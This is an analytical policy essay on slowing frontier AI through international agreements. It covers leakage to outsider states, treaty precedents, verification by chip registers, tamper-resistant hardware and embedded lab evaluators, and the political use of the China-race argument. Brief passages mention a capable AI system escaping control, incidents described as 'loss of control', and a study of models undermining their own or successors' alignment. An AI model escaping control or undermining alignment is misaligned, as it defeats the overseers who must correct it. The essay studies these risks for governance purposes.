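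Trade penalties worked best in the ozone case, where outsiders needed members' markets and could buy substitutes for the banned chemicals. Some AI developers also depend on foreign customers, but a military project or a lab that sells mainly at home would lose little from trade penalties. And a government that believes advanced AI will decide who dominates the world has no obvious substitute for it. Penalties are more likely to work if members also offer outsiders a cheap alternative, such as access to safe models or to chips for ordinary uses.

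Taiwan would again be a special case, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but probably couldn't sign a treaty between states. An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, for non-members that follow the rules and report their data, would let Taiwan take part without joining and spare members from having to decide whether it is a state.

Losing suppliers can slow an outsider that can't make what it needs. Few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so members of an AI agreement could start with more control over supply than the MTCR's members had. But outsiders can become suppliers themselves, as happened with missiles. China kept its promises only while it valued what the United States offered in return, and it interpreted them narrowly.

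Stigma was strongest when people could see or measure the harm. New Zealanders could detect fallout from French tests, and landmine victims were the focus of a worldwide campaign. A dangerous training run leaves no fallout, and the public may admire the country that completes it. A serious accident traced to one developer could change public opinion. Even then, the European withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that governments will accept stigma when they feel threatened.

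Reciprocity depends on whether outsiders believe members have really stopped. In 1991 other countries could tell that the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing, because seismometers detect most underground explosions. In 1972 Soviet officials could not tell whether America had stopped making biological weapons, and some had heard that it was still making them. A pause in AI training is closer to the biological weapons case, since outsiders could not confirm even Anthropic's announced delay. Any false claim by an American agency could do lasting damage.

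The treaties that worked best also dealt with harms that build up gradually. Sixty atmospheric nuclear tests by states outside the Partial Test Ban Treaty added to the world's fallout, but most of the treaty's benefit remained. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was again producing a banned CFC, and researchers later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer suffered little damage. These cases fit the volume condition, so they are useful precedents for criminal misuse of AI.

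These five treaties are much weaker precedents for the dangers that fit the first-builder condition. One landmine can kill a few people, and members can respond after a violation. If one very capable AI system escaped control, they might not be able to respond. Biological weapons are the closest of the five to that danger, and they are also the case where a major power cheated on a huge scale for years.

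The Soviet Union hid much of its large biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. A defector exposed the programme 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Frontier AI training should be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it needs so many chips and so much electricity, but AI data centres also have civilian uses that could provide similar cover. Members of an AI agreement would also need to detect a forbidden project far sooner, because frontier AI can advance a great deal in six months.

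## Whether a partial agreement builds verification and draws in other states

A partial agreement might be worth having even if leakage made it harmful at first, because members could learn to check each other's compliance and outsiders could join later. Shulman warned against steps that make a global arrangement only slightly more likely, so it matters how much a partial agreement would have to raise that likelihood to be worth having.

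In the earlier first-builder example, the leaky agreement raised total risk from 0.210 to 0.228. Suppose a wider agreement would cut total risk to 0.10 and has a 10 percent chance of happening anyway. Expected risk without the leaky agreement is then 0.199. The leaky agreement breaks even only if it raises the chance of a wider one to about 23 percent. Practising verification without slowing down gives up none of the lead, so any increase it produced in the chance of a wider agreement would lower expected risk.

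### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's, is the practice that has gone furthest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

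Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR this kind of access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but can't see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material.

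METR published its first results on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. An evaluator with inside access can therefore publicly contradict a company, at least when the company has invited it in.

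Readers can't check METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold secrets that might help its competitors move faster. But the redactions also prevent those competitors from confirming that Anthropic is telling the truth, so a Chinese official would have to trust an American nonprofit that Anthropic chose.

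METR's assessment also tested how a limit on the pace of AI progress might be verified, although it was not designed to, because it measured how fast capabilities grow. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. If an agreement limited growth to 1.5 times the old rate, the same data could indicate either compliance or a serious breach. Limits on compute or required waiting periods would be easier to police.

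OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November it signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff the assessors may speak to and can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property. One researcher says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

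Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme to embed evaluators but says it doesn't meet Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same promise but carried it out on very different terms. An agreement could set common terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so four rivals have already accepted the same evaluator.

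Three researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem at every lab they visited.

### Chips, data centres and incidents

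No government appears to have let a rival's inspectors count its AI chips or check what they are used for. The most detailed plan for such inspections is in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into sites open to inspection. They would submit a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

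Members could learn a good deal by testing verification among themselves, starting with how many of their own chips they can find. They would learn less about the chips that matter most, such as those smuggled into China. Nobody knows how many of those there are, and a register kept by democracies would do little to help count them.

A technical alternative has a similar limitation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how the chip has been used. Inspectors would take apart a random sample of new devices. If a cheat had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices and inspectors tested one in 1,000 of all new devices, they would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of picking at least one compromised device. Testing three in 1,000 would raise the chance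 to 95 percent.

But rivals also have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that the two sides design the processor together, or that each side supplies its own and the device works only if both processors agree. A club without China can't try either method, and China might reject a design the club had finished without it.

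Washington and Beijing agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, and neither had to slow AI development first. Incident reporting therefore already includes China, the main outsider, at least on paper. The hard part may be deciding what to report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may well dispute that count, and two governments could just as easily disagree about which incidents qualify.

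### How membership could grow

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow if the United States and China lead. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions where that was not enough. They consider wider membership necessary because they think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months, and a US-China halt without global enforcement perhaps a couple of years.

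The draft treaty makes chips the main reason to join. Only members could own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. They would be stricter about chipmaking equipment, refusing it even to a member that seemed likely to divert it or leave the treaty. Outsiders would also need permission to buy ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including many of those in phones and cars.

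A government would give up far more than frontier AI by staying out on those terms. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the threat is strongest against countries that depend on members' goods. It would probably bring in a country that buys all its chips abroad long before it brought in China, which makes some of its own.

Members can also promise restraint that takes effect only when others make the same promise. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's game, the worst outcome for either side is to hold back alone, and a conditional promise rules that out. It causes no leakage in the meantime because nobody has slowed down. But the condition may never be met. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some of them still have not. A lower threshold would start the agreement sooner but leave more countries outside it.

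Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. They describe this as trading throttling for pacing, so the pressure would have to stop once China agreed. Amodei wants chip controls to preserve the American lead. If those controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to slow down.

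How well a threat would work is uncertain. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers, which suggests its government can tolerate losing some American supplies. But Chinese companies evidently still want advanced chips, since they work hard to rent them abroad. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many high-tech products need.

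### When a member would cheat

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when an agreement between two blocs would hold. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and winning an AI race is worth more than 1. If one bloc cheats, the other eventually finds out and both race. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Cheating pays if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning > 1

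In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A bloc then gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent. The table shows the formula's results for other values.

| Value of winning | Catastrophe 10% likely | Catastrophe 30% likely | Catastrophe 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Cheating never pays |
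| 2 | 56% | 71% | Cheating never pays |
| 3 | 37% | 48% | 67% |

Verification works by reducing the cheater's head start. If the other bloc notices at once, each has about a 50 percent chance of winning, and cheating pays in only two of the nine cases. If the cheater can work in secret long enough to have an 80 percent chance, it pays in six. (The paper also gives a level of catastrophe risk above which cheating never pays, but misstates it. By its own inequality, the level is 1 − 1/value of winning, or one third in the main example.)

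The same calculation shows whether a leader would join in the first place. With an 80 percent chance of winning and the main example's other values, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader and the agreement is worth 1, so the leader would stay out. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 20 percent, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join. The other bloc could also offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader above 1.

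The model leaves out states outside the agreement, although they can make members less likely to comply. If fear of being overtaken by an outsider reduced the value of the agreement from 1 to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 74 to 59 percent, unless the outsider also made cheating less attractive. The model also treats defeat as no better than catastrophe, though Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If surviving a defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 74 to 68 percent.

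Chips that blocked forbidden work would make cheating harder. But a bloc that got around the controls would have a bigger advantage, because the controls would still restrict its rival's chips.

### Why members might stay

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute agreed by the NATO countries and China, but not by some weaker AI developers. Finke assumes that members have no technical means of stopping one another from breaking the cap, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would have more reason to comply if countries with advanced AI kept trading with countries without it, but Finke is uncertain whether this trade would continue.

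Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time a new organisation would draft conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, misuse and harm to society. If members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government may find it easier to accept a limit with a known end than one that could last forever, and it has less reason to cheat if it can leave lawfully. But Finke warns that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the time preparing to race.

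A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke has in mind a case where an outsider obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so members could still leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically reach the frontier, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

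The MIRI draft is much harder to leave, because a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If an outsider built a data centre in four months, a member that gave notice on the first day would remain bound for another eight months. The draft instead relies on members to stop the outsider. Those terms might hold a coalition together, but a government with many chips would hesitate to sign them.

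Threats from outsiders have contributed to a treaty exit before. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". It did not blame Russia, its treaty partner. It also argued that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse, so outsiders were only part of the reason.

### Whether a club would harden the blocs

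Beijing described the September calls for pacing as a "Cold War playbook". If China sees a club of democracies the same way, the club could make a wider agreement less likely and fail the break-even test, even if its inspectors learned a great deal.

The phrase is weaker evidence than it sounds. Amodei's September plan combined a slowdown with chip controls meant to keep China behind, and China objects to those controls with or without a slowdown. The calls also did not stop diplomacy. Later that month the two governments agreed to their AI dialogue, and in November Xi called for coordination on safety. China's reaction is therefore mainly evidence against tying a slowdown to containment. But neither government has agreed to discuss limits on the pace of development, so it is too early to say the calls did no harm.

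A club could do more lasting damage by settling the rules before China joins. China would then have to accept thresholds, inspectors and equipment chosen by its rivals. It has asked Washington to prove that any rules would bind American companies equally, and evaluators embedded in those companies could help provide that proof. They would be more convincing if someone other than the companies chose them and Chinese experts could see some of the evidence.

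Pressure could also turn a reluctant outsider into an enemy. The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁴ operations without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about four times that amount for R1, which it released in January 2025. A country outside the treaty could therefore face sabotage or, as a last resort, military action for training a model like one that anybody can now download. Members would promise not to treat such action as a provocation, but the targeted country would not have made that promise.

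### Preparing before deciding

The Institute for Progress wants governments to build the ability to slow frontier AI development before they decide whether to use it. Preparation causes no leakage, and China could help design the system from the start.

Experience in 2026 supports much of this approach. Companies let evaluators in without any agreement to limit the pace of AI, so some of the benefits of verification don't depend on an agreement that shortens the lead. But access without a limit on pace doesn't test whether a company will keep a promise that costs it money, or how outsiders will respond. Anthropic's training delay offers an easy way to test one point. If METR's staff could see the company's earlier schedules, they could confirm that the date moved.

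Scher and colleagues give a strong reason not to prepare for too long. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years inspectors would have to watch clusters about 27 times smaller to maintain the same control, and there would be many more chips to find. Governments could slow that loss of control by starting a register of chips now, while they are still deciding whether to set limits.

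## How leakage claims are used to oppose restraint

The argument that restraint would help China is older than the current proposals to slow frontier AI, and politicians and companies have used it against much milder rules. They have seldom estimated how much work would move or how much each rule would reduce the American lead.

### The race with China as a lobbying argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting American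 work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

The lobbying has since become much better funded. In 2025, the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China gain AI superiority.

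Supporters of restraint have funders too. Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and tighter chip controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

Companies have used the race with China to argue for opposite policies, so the claim that America must beat China is little help in judging any particular rule. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China to win the race, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. OpenAI, in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules.

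When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved President Trump right to rescind the previous administration's executive order on AI, which he said had hamstrung American companies. He complained that the administration hadn't asked whether China would do the same. But R1 showed only that a Chinese lab was close behind. To support his claim, Sacks also needed to show that the order had slowed American labs, or that DeepSeek would have done less without it.

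### Predictions that companies would leave California

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill would encourage developers to move to other states or countries, but did not estimate how many would move.

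Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, warned the sponsor of the state's AI safety bill, Senator Scott Wiener, of a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). OpenAI (2024) quoted her warning in its own letter against the bill. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*.

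Others put more weight on China. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would weaken America's global lead in technology. The firm also paid for a website that told Californians the bill would let China take the lead on AI.

The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* reports that Wiener called the fear of an exodus "nonsensical", because the law would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. A developer that moved to Texas would still have had to comply or give up its Californian customers. Wiener's answer is weaker for start-ups, which might choose another state because they expected California to add more rules later. The article also reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices because of the uncertainty. Even if that is right, a paused office expansion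 is weak evidence of where a company would train its models.

Suppose, though, that a fifth of the work covered by the bill had moved to Texas and escaped the law. The same staff would have built much the same models there, so the risk ratio would have been close to 1. The other four-fifths would still have become safer. Relocation would therefore have made the law less effective, but not worse than no law. The harm would have fallen on California's economy, and in its letter, NVCA also warned that even a slight migration could reduce the state's tax revenue. A state government can legitimately worry about that, but it doesn't show that the bill would have made AI more dangerous.

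Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. However, Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. It is hard to tell how much the predictions that AI companies would leave influenced him. The leading labs stayed after he signed the milder SB 53 a year later, but that does not prove the predictions wrong.

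### What officials said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for pacing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* interprets this as a message to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Trump had warned in August that their opposition could give China the upper hand.

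Because of the chip controls, a data centre that one American county rejects is more likely to go to another county or a friendly country than to China. To show that local opposition helps China, Bessent would need evidence that it would lead America and its allies to build less in total.

On 13 September, Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but named no rules, and that he blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces". The next day he called the concerns a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. If the danger is a hoax, a slowdown has drawbacks but no benefit, so evidence that leakage is low would not make it worthwhile.

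House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Two days later he said that a moratorium would lose America its edge, but that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). Sacks likewise told the labs that he would support them if they slowed down because their unreleased models were frightening, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

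If slowing down gives China the lead, it does so whether Congress or the companies decide to slow down. Johnson and Sacks therefore seem to object to compulsion more than to slowing down. They could reply that a company can speed up again as soon as China gets close, while a law takes time to repeal. That is an advantage of voluntary restraint, although a law could include a clause suspending it if China gets close.

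These officials were talking mainly about who is first, so they needed to show that the proposed restraint would use up the American lead, not that China would speed up. In their reported remarks, none of them compared the length of the restraint with the size of the lead. A six-week delay would use up far less of the lead than a halt lasting years.

The administration was also divided. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called Amodei's safeguards "pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’*. By early October Bessent was criticising AI "alarmism" but conceding that more cooperation with China was desirable, as International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports.

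### Treating a mutual agreement as a unilateral one

Some critics raise the objection to unilateral restraint even against proposals that would bind China. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a response to the July letter on pacing, calls an agreement with China "unilateral technological disarmament". It argues that few people in China share the fear of AI and that inspectors could not check what Chinese companies were doing, so an agreement would slow only the United States.

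This reasoning is sound if its premise about inspection is true, because an agreement that one side can break in secret may bind only the other. But Dossier offers little support for the premise beyond pointing out that AI gives off no gases for satellites to detect. Satellites can see large data centres, and the letter asked governments to develop the tools that might make verification possible. A critic who thinks the tools will fail has a reason not to sign a treaty that depends on them, but a much weaker reason not to build and test them.

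Dossier uses the Paris climate agreement as its historical example, saying that America cut its emissions under it while China did nothing. Paris is a poor model of a verified mutual limit, since each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. China did act on some of its targets, and in 2024 it reached the wind and solar capacity it had promised for 2030. The United States has also left the agreement twice, so Paris did not trap it.

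Scott Alexander's satirical dialogue for Astral Codex Ten is about the same substitution. His supporter of a pause keeps offering the opponent better objections, such as that China might refuse to negotiate or might sign and then cheat, or that a pause might delay the benefits of AI. The opponent ignores them all. The supporter then quotes the campaign group PauseAI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all want restraint that includes China. Krueger proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

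Alexander says that anyone who complains about demands for a unilateral pause should name the person making them. That is a reasonable request, and critics can meet it. The plans of Irving and Lifland, and the Sanders-Casar bill, would all begin with a pause that did not bind China, so critics can fairly object to them as partial restraint. Supporters make the opposite mistake if they answer these critics as though every proposal were mutual.

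### What the threat of relocation won in Europe

European climate policy shows that industries can gain a lot by claiming that regulation will drive production elsewhere. The European Union originally gave manufacturers most of their carbon permits free, but planned to make them buy more from 2013. Each plant would have a benchmark, an allowance based on the cleanest producers of the same product, and the share of it given free would fall from 80 percent in 2013 to 30 percent in 2020. Carbon-intensive industries persuaded lawmakers that this would damage their competitiveness, and the EU agreed to keep giving the full benchmark free to any sector it judged to be at risk of leakage.

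In *Industry Compensation Under Relocation Risk* (2013), published in the *American Economic Review* the following year, Martin, Muûls and colleagues tested whether that risk was real. In 2009, their team telephoned managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries and asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production elsewhere or close. The interviewers scored each answer from 1 for no harm to 5 for complete closure, with 3 meaning a loss of at least 10 percent of production or jobs.

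The average score was 1.87, or 2.14 among firms already in the carbon market. There was no industry in which the average firm expected to close and leave Europe. The managers did not know anyone would score their answers, so they had less reason to exaggerate. But they were predicting their response to future policy, and a carbon price much higher than they had in mind could have changed their answers.

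The EU's test for leakage risk was also poorly targeted. A sector qualified for the exemption if its carbon costs exceeded 30 percent of its value added, if its trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 30 percent of its market, or if carbon costs exceeded 5 percent and trade exceeded 10 percent. Most sectors qualified through trade alone. In the interviews, carbon costs were strongly related to a firm's vulnerability, but trade was not. Martin and colleagues estimated that governments could raise about €3 billion more a year by exempting heavily traded sectors only if they also had at least moderate carbon costs.

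The warnings did have some basis, however. Glass, cement, iron and steel were among the most exposed industries in the interviews. Free permits also gave plants some reason to stay, because a plant that closed lost them. Martin and colleagues calculated that the EU could have more than halved the expected job losses from relocation, without giving away more permits, by directing free permits to the firms whose decisions the permits would change most.

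A government that heard similar warnings from AI developers could investigate them the same way, by asking each developer in confidence what it would move, where it would find the chips, and what would persuade it to stay. Exempting the whole industry would give up the most and, in AI, would leave little to regulate.

### Free riders as a reason to do nothing

In *Discourses of climate delay* (2020), Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues list 12 kinds of argument that people who accept climate change use to justify doing little about it. They drew up the list themselves and refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and media coverage from four countries. One kind is the "free rider" excuse, the claim that others will take advantage of whoever acts first. Their example is an Australian politician who said that stopping his country's emissions altogether would have no impact because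 other countries would emit more.

That would be true only if leakage were 100 percent. The average forecast for carbon policies is 14 percent. Because the politician's claim was about leakage, economists could check it against a number, unlike a general complaint that other countries are not doing their share.

Lamb and colleagues write that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. They describe how the arguments work without judging anyone's motives. Their list cannot show whether a particular claim is false or how much influence it had. The same warning about outsiders could be an excuse when used against light reporting rules and a serious objection to a long American halt.

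Fear of free riders may also explain less of the inaction on climate than people assume. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) reviewed data, archives and interviews with policymakers and found only weak evidence that governments hold back because others might free ride. Governments often adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and domestic conflict between those who gained and those who lost could explain this pattern. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* reports that the Bush administration abandoned the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 after relentless lobbying by the oil industry, and that the EU set up its carbon market anyway.

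Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute that conclusion. Aklin and Mildenberger assume that if free riding mattered, governments would match one another's policies and would do nothing without a treaty. Free riding need not produce either result, and it produces neither in Hoel's model. Aklin and Mildenberger accept that free riding and domestic conflict often fit the same facts, so their work is better evidence that domestic conflict matters than that free riding doesn't.

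Domestic conflict over AI is easy to find. Start-ups and investors fought SB 1047, and residents are fighting data centres. Some developers also want rules that others regard as a way to shut out competitors. Sacks accused Amodei of this in September. If these conflicts are the main obstacle to restraint, opponents might still resist it after a treaty bound China, even though they would have lost one of their best arguments.

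### The same fear as a reason for wider restraint

Someone who stands to gain from a leakage claim can still be right, as the cement and steel makers partly were. People can also accept such a claim without concluding that restraint is a mistake. In 2026 the EU began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, and it is phasing out free permits for the industries the charge protects. The ozone treaty's negotiators also responded to the threat of leakage with a trade ban.

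Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave threat, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026). Bessent used the threat to argue for building, but Amodei used it to argue for chip controls and better security alongside a slowdown.

Repeating the claim can also help make it true. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times call the American debate over pacing a "silent AI Cold War", which gives opponents of restraint in China an argument of their own. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI plan, which says the United States is racing for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

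### Four tests for a serious claim

A listener can ask four things of anyone who says that outsiders will defeat a proposed restraint:

- **Channel.** How would development move, or how would an outsider get ahead?
- **Rate.** How much would move, or how much of the lead would the restraint use up?
- **Comparison.** What would happen with no agreement?
- **Coverage.** Which additional members, or what other measures, would answer the objection?

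In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) make one of the more carefully argued cases against binding limits. They conclude that if America accepts limits, other nations will catch up or even race ahead, but they don't explain how American limits would speed up anyone else. They also begin by saying that most AI innovation comes from or depends on American industry, science and capital, which suggests that other nations might slow down too. They don't estimate the size of America's lead or how quickly other nations would close it.

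They argue better when they compare a treaty with no treaty. Without new limits, they expect continued American leadership to bring large benefits, and they think AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. If they are right, a treaty would bring little benefit. But they wrote in January 2025, well before the accidents of 2026, and would now have to defend their view of the danger again.

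Some opponents of restraint argue that safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations. To verify compliance, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which these opponents think rivals are very unlikely to grant. Even an agreement that every country signed would not satisfy them, so their case rests on verification. A successful trial of inspections between rivals would be the best evidence against it.

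In his September plan, Amodei shares the worry about China but supports restraint. He names leakage channels such as chip sales and distillation, describes the disaster he fears if there is no slowdown, and proposes extending coverage from democratic countries to authoritarian ones.

His argument is weakest on the rate, because he estimates the present lead but not how much of it pacing would use up or how much his controls on China would restore. Anthropic's commercial interest in those controls is another reason to ask for the figures. To justify a year of pacing, he would need to show that the existing lead and the months gained from tighter controls together exceed the months American labs would lose.
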